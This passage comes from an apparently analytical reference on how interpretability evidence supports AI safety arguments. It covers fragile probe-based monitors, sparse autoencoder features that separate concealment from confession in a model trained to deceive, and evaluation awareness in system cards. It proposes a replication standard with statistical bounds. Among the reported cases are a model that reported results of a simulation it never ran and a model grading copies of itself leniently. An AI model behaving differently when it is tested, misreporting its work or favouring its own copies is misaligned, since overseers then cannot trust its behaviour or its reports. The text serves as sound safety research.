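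But the direction lost much of its steering effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions, even though the network and the error the researchers wanted to correct stayed the same. The probe had picked up something tied to the prompt's layout. A developer who validated the monitor and then tidied up the prompt could have disabled much of the safeguard.

How researchers read the activations can matter as much. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study posted online, used an open model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. A consistent set of features was more active when the model concealed something than when it confessed. The result held on independently released datasets when the study measured only the model's own replies, but disappeared when it averaged over the whole conversation. Some of the features also reflected language patterns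 already present before the deceptive training, so a monitor based on them might respond to writing style.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to include interpretability results in the documents they publish with new models. Three examples from Anthropic show what the evidence covers.

One safety question is whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a detailed alignment assessment. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic found growing signs of evaluation awareness during post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text. Sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations also became active more often. The researchers then steered the model along those features to see how its behaviour would change.

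Anthropic studied the question again in Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's card, reports that internal measurements suggested the model was aware of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. When the researchers suppressed the directions associated with this awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with this steering, it showed misaligned behaviour less often than two earlier models did without steering. A companion summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that the sparse autoencoder used in the card's internal analyses was trained on a snapshot from post-training.

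The summary treats behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios as a more reliable signal. That is reasonable only if the measurement rarely misses awareness. If it detected half of all cases, the true share of affected scenarios would be about 58%.

The third example is the card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a system that turns an activation into a written description. Another Claude model looked for discrepancies between these descriptions and what Mythos 5.1 had written. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 reported the results of a simulation it had no means of running. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". People reviewed the patterns that emerged, and Anthropic concluded that none of them indicated significant misalignment.

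All the activations in this analysis came from an early snapshot, whereas most of the card's other tests used the final one. Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had also already flagged most of the transcripts. The method could explain the motives behind suspicious behaviour, but the sample would rarely have included cases where normal behaviour concealed a bad motive.

| Model | Safety claim | Method | Checkpoint examined | Repetition |
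|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | How far good behaviour depends on recognising a test | Autoencoder features and steering | Several stages of post-training | A similar test on Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview | Suppressing test awareness has limited effects on deception and power-seeking | Steering | Autoencoder trained on a post-training snapshot | A related test on Sonnet 4.5 came earlier |
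| Mythos 5.1 | No sign of significant misalignment in the model's internal states | Written descriptions of activations | An early snapshot | The same method on Opus 5 |

Anthropic carried out all the repetitions in the table. They count as transfer tests because each new model comes from a different training recipe. Some findings seem to recur. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. It also reported that Mythos 5 represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out, and the 5.1 analysis found a similar pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another section on model internals in the card for version 5.2, so Anthropic is at least continuing to examine the internals of new versions.

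The conclusion of the alignment assessment in the Mythos 5.1 card rests mainly on behaviour. The card presents the internal analysis as a check on that conclusion, in its discussion of the assessment's reliability. Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", but for reasons unrelated to interpretability, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

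### What each safety argument needs

Whether a finding needs to be repeated on retrained agents depends on how the safety argument uses it. Four common steps in safety arguments need different kinds of repetition, in addition to a basic rerun.

| Step in the argument | Repetition it needs |
|---|---|
| This mechanism is present | Reanalysis of the deployed checkpoint, including an intervention |
| This mechanism is absent | Reanalysis of the deployed checkpoint with several methods, each shown to detect the mechanism where it is known to exist |
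| This monitor reads the right signal | Reanalysis of the deployed checkpoint and transfer tests on new prompts and environments |
| The next model will be the same | Retraining tests with several seeds and transfer tests across versions |

There is a good case that a checkpoint claim is enough for the exact model in use. A company may serve one set of weights to millions of people. Those users will never talk to the models that other seeds would have produced, so their safety doesn't depend on whether those models share the same mechanism. On this view, the money for a second frontier training run would be better spent on examining the first model more thoroughly.

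I would accept this for claims that a mechanism is present, provided that the developer examined the weights it actually released.

Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because both are the same underlying model. This inference is sound for claims about the weights. The analysis of Mythos 5.1's activations gives weaker support for claims about the final model, because it used an early snapshot and training continued afterward.

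A deployed system can also contain more than one model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may take over the conversation: Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity blocks, and Opus 5 for biology and AI research. Anthropic found that the switch made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. Evidence about the internals of Fable 5.1 doesn't cover replies from either older model.

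Claims that something is absent from a model are harder to support, even for a single checkpoint. In the web-agent study, Aghzal and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders and found no interpretable feature behind the invalid actions, but a simple probe on the same model could predict those actions. Researchers using only the autoencoders might have concluded that there was nothing to find. Researchers can test whether a method detects a known fault by using a model trained to have it, like the deceptive one in the concealment study. A method that passes this test may still miss a fault that arises naturally, because that fault may look different inside the network.

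Developers need to test a monitor under the conditions in which it will run, including changes of prompt, tool and task, and validate it again whenever the model changes. Retraining tests show whether the procedure for building the monitor works reliably. If the procedure produced an accurate monitor for nine out of ten retrained small models, a developer would have some reason to try it on a large one, but would still have to check the large model's monitor.

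The claim that the next model will be the same needs the most evidence and currently has the least. Anthropic found a small behavioural change of this kind between models. Opus 4.7 graded transcripts more leniently when told that another copy of Claude had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since then to show this bias clearly, although the bias was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. An evaluator who found no clear bias in a model released between the two would have been wrong to assume the same of Mythos 5.1.

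The effect is small and concerns only behaviour, so it can't show how often mechanisms change between models. It is still a reason to test each new version instead of assuming it works like the previous one.

### Legal duties and outside audits

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results, with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Providers must keep the documentation up to date.

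These provisions concern the model a company places on the market, so they fit checkpoint claims best. They don't require a company to retrain a model or repeat an interpretability analysis with other methods. Mahale's proposed rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file would add such a requirement.

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under that framework, outside evaluators test different versions of a model, and their findings contribute to Anthropic's decisions about risk and release, though the company ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

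Auditors of interpretability evidence would benefit most from access to the weights, the analysis code and the flagged transcripts. They could then rerun the Mythos 5.1 analysis on the final snapshot, add transcripts that no monitor had flagged, and try a second method, all without another frontier training run.

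## A reporting and replication standard for safety evidence

To repeat an analysis, an auditor needs access to the model's weights, an exact description of what to repeat, and a statement of what result would count against the finding. Several groups have proposed rules for interpretability research or for experiments on reinforcement learning agents. A safety argument about what happens inside an agent needs parts of both sets of rules.

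### Guidelines from continuous review

Researchers often find problems in an interpretability paper after it is published and describe them in blog comments or on chat servers, where the information soon gets lost. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for such criticism, along with replications, negative results and unfinished experiments. Users could comment on a single plot and record the assumptions behind each claim. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn people following the claims that depend on it. Practices that proved useful would gradually become guidelines that the community could keep revising.

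The proposal has precedents in other fields. MIAME, from 2001, lists the minimum information biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented study. A model flags short descriptions of patients as urgent if they suggest a heart attack, and researchers use activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditors record the checkpoint, seeds, hardware, code version and test set. They then inspect the altered prompts and reproduce the main plots using new prompts. Everything matches, but the researchers had measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had seemed important have almost no effect or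 the opposite effect.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can answer "urgent", "not urgent" or "unclear", with scores of 1, 1 and 2. The probability of "urgent" is

e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e²) = 21%

If a patch only lowers the score for "unclear" to 0, the probability of "urgent" doubles to 42%, even though the model still scores "urgent" and "not urgent" equally. Rerunning the original analysis would give the same misleading result.

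The draft guidelines are mainly about language models. They cover seeds, checkpoints and training logs, and include a suggestion to rerun published experiments with different starting weights. But they don't specify how many networks to retrain or how to interpret a mix of successes and failures, and they don't mention environment versions. Lan and colleagues also have yet to recruit the active users the platform needs.

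### Five dimensions of evaluation

In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
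| Stability | Does the finding hold after changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Share of performance lost after ablating them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

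For stability across seeds, they give the formula

*A* = 1/(*K*(*K* − 1)) · Σ Align(*F*ᵢ, *F*ⱼ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

*K* is the number of times a researcher trains or applies the interpretability method, *F*ᵢ is the set of features or mechanisms found with seed *i*, and Align measures how similar two sets are. Suppose three searches for a circuit in the grid agent give pairwise Jaccard indices of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The sum includes each pair twice, so the score is 3.6/6, or 0.6.

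This score is an average over pairs of runs, which differs from the share of runs that agree. If nine of ten runs find the same circuit and the tenth finds one with no overlap, 36 of the 45 pairs match and the score is 0.8.

A larger limitation for agents is that all *K* runs may analyse the same network, so a score of 1 could mean only that the method always gives the same answer about one checkpoint. Barez and colleagues also list consistency across checkpoints as a measure of stability, but they don't give a formula for it or say how many agents to retrain. Researchers could apply the existing formula to retrained agents by letting *F*ᵢ stand for the mechanisms in agent *i*. Align would then have to compare mechanisms by function rather than by unit number.

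Another stability measure can make results look more stable when researchers test fewer settings. It divides the gap between the best and worst results across settings by the average result. If a probe scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with three settings, its sensitivity is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Adding a fourth setting with a score of 0.4 raises this to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the settings tried. Barez and colleagues accept that other measures may suit some studies better, that many thresholds are arbitrary, and that evaluating all five dimensions may be too expensive for large studies.

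### Designing experiments on agents

Guidance on reinforcement learning experiments deals more directly with retraining. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an individual agent from the algorithm and settings that produced it, much as a biologist distinguishes one rat from its subspecies. This is close to the distinction between a checkpoint and a recipe.

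Patterson and colleagues show how a few runs can miss a rare failure. About 5% of the DQN agents they trained on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, performed very badly. Ten runs will include none of these agents 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so a researcher could easily conclude that the algorithm is reliable. In this case, about 20 runs were enough to reveal the variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately. Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few.

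To describe how individual agents vary, they recommend *tolerance intervals*, which are ranges that contain at least a chosen share of agents with a chosen level of confidence. A one-sided version would suit many interpretability findings. If a researcher trains 29 agents independently and fits a probe to each, they can be 95% confident that at least 90% of agents trained with the same recipe would match or exceed the lowest probe accuracy among the 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05.

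They also recommend separate random seeds for the agent and the environment. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether training an agent to predict the next state, in addition to its usual task, changes the *stable rank* of its weights, a measure of how many directions the weights make substantial use of. The version with the extra task has a larger network, so setting its starting weights uses more random numbers. If the agent and environment share one random number generator, the two versions will start in different places and see different data, even with the same seed. Separate generators give both versions the same starting positions.

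This makes it easier to compare two recipes. Suppose that a measurement has a standard deviation of 10 under each recipe, and that results from matched runs have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the difference is then

√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10) = 6.3

compared with 14.1 for unmatched runs. The matched design needs only a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. But matching doesn't help to estimate how often one recipe produces a mechanism. For that, each run needs a new agent seed and a new environment seed.

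Patterson and colleagues also warn against picking the best result and reporting it as if it were the only one. Suppose interventions at ten layers all have a true success rate of 50%, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates will be 57.7% on average. Testing the chosen layer again on new data removes this bias. When the choice is between training settings, the new test needs agents trained with new seeds.

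In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) address the narrower question of how many runs researchers need to compare the average returns of two algorithms. They trained two sets of five HalfCheetah agents with the same implementation of DDPG and still found a significant difference between the sets (p = 0.031). For two different versions, they calculated that five runs of each would miss a difference of 1,382 points 51% of the time, and ten runs of each would miss it 19% of the time.

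Such calculations depend on knowing how much the runs vary, and a small pilot study often underestimates the variation. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs. In one of their examples, a pilot of five runs could lead researchers to plan for seven runs when they needed 17. Their method can help compare the average probe accuracy of two recipes, but it doesn't estimate what share of one recipe's agents contain a mechanism.

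General checklists leave the same gap. Bai and colleagues note that leading machine-learning conferences ask about statistical significance and the reproducibility of main results. Their own checklist also tests whether the code runs and whether findings extend to new models. A paper could still report error bars from thousands of episodes and share working code while studying only one trained agent.

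### What to report

The standard proposed in the rest of this section is this reference's own, although it borrows from all these sources. A study that supports a safety argument about an agent's internals should report:

1. The claim and its scope: whether it concerns a checkpoint, a recipe or agents in general, and whether the evidence shows that information is present or that the agent uses it.
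2. A hash of the checkpoint, which is a short string computed from the weights file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash.
3. The full training recipe, with the versions of the libraries, simulator and environment, and any options such as sticky actions.
4. How the researchers chose the checkpoint, and how many others they trained or examined.
5. The number of training seeds, with agent and environment seeds listed separately. Seeds for fitting probes and sampling data belong in a different list.
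6. The analysis specification and every alternative that the researchers tried.
7. Results for null baselines, such as an untrained network, random labels and random interventions of the same size.
8. Failed cases, including agents, situations and components that the explanation doesn't fit, and the total number examined.

The fifth item prevents a common overstatement of sample size. A team that fits five probes to each of four agents should report that its 20 probe results come from only four agents. The fourth and sixth items let readers judge how much selection may have improved the result.

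Before training new agents, the researchers should also write down what would count as finding the mechanism in each one. Otherwise, they could relax the criterion when an agent fails to meet it, and the new runs would no longer test the original claim.

### How many retrained agents are enough

When *n* independently trained agents all pass a test for some mechanism, the one-sided 95% lower bound on *q*, the share of the recipe's agents that would pass it, is

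*q*_L = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If only *k* of the *n* agents pass, the bound is the value of *q* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* agents from *n*. These formulas give the following bounds:

| Number of agents | Lower bound if all pass | Lower bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
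| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

To support a claim about at least 99% of agents, 299 would have to pass without a failure.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. If all four agents pass, someone who initially considered every value of *q* equally likely would put the chance that the next agent passes at 5/6, or 83%. The bound is lower, but it suits a safety argument better because it doesn't depend on prior beliefs about the recipe.

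Several common practices make runs less independent than they look. Agents fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share its peculiarities, and agents trained with one environment seed may share an unusual set of levels. Leaving out agents that fail the interpretability test, or training new batches until one succeeds, makes the bound meaningless. If only half of a recipe's agents have a mechanism, all four agents in a batch will pass 6.25% of the time, but there is a 48% chance that at least one of ten such batches will pass in full. Researchers therefore need to report every batch.

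The bound also concerns the share of agents that pass the test, which may exceed the share that have the mechanism. Suppose the test wrongly passes 20% of agents without it. Ten passes out of ten still put the pass rate above 74%, but the bound on the mechanism itself falls to

(0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 68%

The null baselines help estimate this error rate. If an untrained network often passes, researchers need a stricter test before they train more agents.

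### What to repeat

How much a finding must be repeated depends on how a safety argument uses it. Every use also requires a rerun by someone outside the original team.

| Claim in the safety argument | Minimum repetition | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent has this mechanism and uses it | Reanalysis of the deployed checkpoint with a second method, including an intervention | Both methods support the claim, and random interventions of the same size don't have the same effect |
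| The deployed agent lacks this mechanism | Reanalysis with at least two methods | Both find nothing, after detecting the mechanism in networks known to have it |
| This monitor works | Reanalysis of the deployed checkpoint, with transfer tests on the prompts, tools and tasks of actual use | Misses and false alarms stay below limits set in advance |
| This recipe usually produces the mechanism | Retraining test with at least ten new seeds, including the intervention on each agent | The lower bound exceeds the share that the argument needs |
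| The finding doesn't depend on the code or environment | Reimplementation and transfer tests, with several seeds on each side | The finding holds in each case, with a separate bound for each |

Ten agents is a compromise. If all ten pass, the recipe produces the mechanism in at least about three quarters of agents, which is enough to say that it "usually" does. An argument that depends on nearly every agent having the mechanism requires testing 59 or more.

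Evidence that a mechanism is absent is the hardest to quantify. If two methods each miss a mechanism 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if both rely on the same sparse autoencoder, their errors may coincide, and the joint miss rate could be close to 20%. The two methods should therefore differ as much as possible.

If a new version has the same hash as the old one, findings about the weights still apply, although a monitor needs new tests whenever the prompts or tools change. If the hash is different, every checkpoint claim lapses until someone repeats the analysis on the new weights, including refitting the probes and rerunning the interventions. This also applies when a developer compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run, since compression can change the activations.

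If the training recipe has changed too, earlier retraining tests are a reason to look for the mechanism in the new agent, but they can't replace a direct check. If the repeated analysis fails, the safety argument loses that evidence, even if the analysis succeeded on the old version.

### The standard applied to a Sokoban agent

The study of path channels, in which Taufeeque and colleagues read a Sokoban network's plan from individual channels, would fill in the form as follows:

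| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | This network stores planned moves in particular channels and uses them to choose its actions. |
| Checkpoint | Training run "bkynosqi", a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million weights. The hash would come from the released file. |
| Recipe | Model-free training for about two billion steps on 10-by-10 Sokoban images. Exact versions would come from the released code. |
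| Choice of checkpoint | One of five networks of this type, already the subject of an earlier study by the same group. |
| Training seeds | One network for developing the explanation and four others for testing parts of it. |
| Analysis specifications | Manual labels for 96 channels, automatic labels with a cut-off of 0.95, and the earlier study's probes. |
| Null baseline | Erasure of random sets of 37 path channels, for comparison with the 37 other channels. |
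| Failed cases | 21 channels with no clear meaning, and unexplained switches between boxes and plans. |

The original network doesn't count towards the retraining test, because the researchers used it to form the hypothesis. All four of the other networks had both short-term and long-term path channels, so the lower bound on the share of agents with both is 47%. Including the original network would have raised this to 55% without adding an independent test. The winner-takes-all pattern may not have appeared in every network. If one of the four lacked it, the lower bound for that pattern would be 25%.

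These bounds depend on the labelling program. One would expect each network to have four channels that hold the next move at the agent's own square, one for each direction. The program found only three in two of the four networks, but it also found only three in the original network, where manual inspection had found four. A rule requiring all four would therefore have failed a network known to have them. Testing the program on the original network first can reveal such errors.

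The study's figures also show why the form should include failed cases and units. The extension pattern is clear in the averaged kernels, but according to a caption, most of the individual kernels shown don't match the idealised version. Many are shifted by a square or include extra squares. The retraining test also used averages, so it supports a claim about the kernels' overall tendency more than a claim about each kernel.

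The erasure result needs a clearer unit. Barez and colleagues define a *necessity score* as the share of performance lost when researchers remove the components. The network normally solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, and erasing its path channels reduced that rate by "57.6%". If this means percentage points, the necessity score is 57.6/76.6, or 0.75. If it means a share of the original rate, the score is 0.58.

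Under the proposed standard, the study supports the claim that this checkpoint has the mechanism and uses it, subject to an outside rerun. It combined several methods with interventions and a comparison with random erasures. The study doesn't yet support the claim about the training recipe, because the retraining test included only four new agents and the study didn't run interventions on any of them. The easiest improvement would be to edit and erase the path channels in those four networks, which requires no further training. Training six more agents would then bring the total to ten.

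### Cost, single runs and closed weights

Rerunning an analysis is usually practical. In the audit by Bai and colleagues, human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. They often spent more than 3.35 hours on repositories written by people, where the automated system took about an hour. Many research groups could also retrain ten small agents. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million weights, and Taufeeque and colleagues chose it partly because it is small enough to study in detail.

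Nobody will train a frontier model ten times to satisfy a reporting standard, and this standard doesn't require it for claims about the deployed weights. But under the standard, the developer can't present a finding from one run as a property of the training recipe. Patterson and colleagues similarly advise researchers who lack the compute to answer a question properly to choose one that they can answer.

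Developers can still use cheaper substitutes, each of which supports a narrower claim:

| Substitute | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining small models | How often a similar recipe produces the mechanism at that size | Larger models may work differently |
| Repeating only the final stage of training | How much that stage varies | All runs share the same pretrained weights |
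| Examining several checkpoints from one run | When the mechanism formed and whether it lasted | The checkpoints are not independent |
| Asking independent analysts to study the same weights | Whether the finding depends on the original team's choices | It reveals nothing about other training runs |
| Preregistering the analysis | Whether the result meets a criterion set in advance | The criterion itself may be poor |

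Checkpoints from one run are especially easy to mistake for separate agents. If a mechanism appears in 20 checkpoints from one run, treating them as independent gives a lower bound of 86%. The correct bound is 5%, because the sample contains only one run.

Independent analysts are most useful when they choose their own methods. The two Sokoban teams shared an author and probed some of the same concepts, so they could have made some of the same mistakes. Preregistration also has limits. In the hypothetical heart-attack study, the researchers could have registered the probability of "urgent" as their measure, followed the plan exactly, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

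Combining substitutes helps when their weaknesses differ. A developer might retrain ten small models to measure how reliably the procedure for finding a mechanism works at that size, then have two outside teams apply the procedure to the large model to test the claim about the deployed weights. Neither step would show what a second large training run would produce.

Closed weights make outside checks harder, but a developer can give auditors access without publishing the model. The auditors could publish the hash of the file they examined and the results of their tests, including failures. The developer would then confirm that the deployed model has the same hash. The public would still have to trust this confirmation, because they can't compute the hash themselves. An auditor with access to the developer's servers could check it.

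### Checklists and false assurance

Some researchers may object that interpretability is changing too quickly for any standard. Lan and colleagues reply that general methods such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, even if particular techniques don't, and that guidelines should set only minimum requirements. This is a good reason to leave the choice of method open. Most of the items proposed here, such as the number of training seeds and which checkpoint was used, will matter whatever method researchers choose.

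A more serious objection is that a completed form can make weak evidence look strong. Bai and colleagues say that passing their checks doesn't guarantee good research. They also found that yes-or-no questions work poorly when the evidence is mixed, since an auditor can't answer "partly". Their system sometimes found more problems without the checklist, because it could explore the project more freely.

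For this reason, the proposed standard has no total score. A study with excellent null baselines and only one training seed should not receive the same mark as one with ten seeds and no baselines, because the two support different claims. Auditors should also have time for open-ended investigation, and the published report should include whatever they find, even if it doesn't fit any item on the form.

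Auditors can also test whether an explanation helps people predict an agent's behaviour. Barez and colleagues propose comparing how accurately people predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanation. For the grid agent, an auditor could choose new boards after the researchers had finalised their explanation, then ask two groups to predict the agent's first move on each. If people with the explanation were right 82% of the time and people without it 80%, the explanation would have added little, even if it was fully documented. The boards should include unusual situations that matter for safety, because on ordinary boards people may predict the agent well just by assuming it will walk to the goal.
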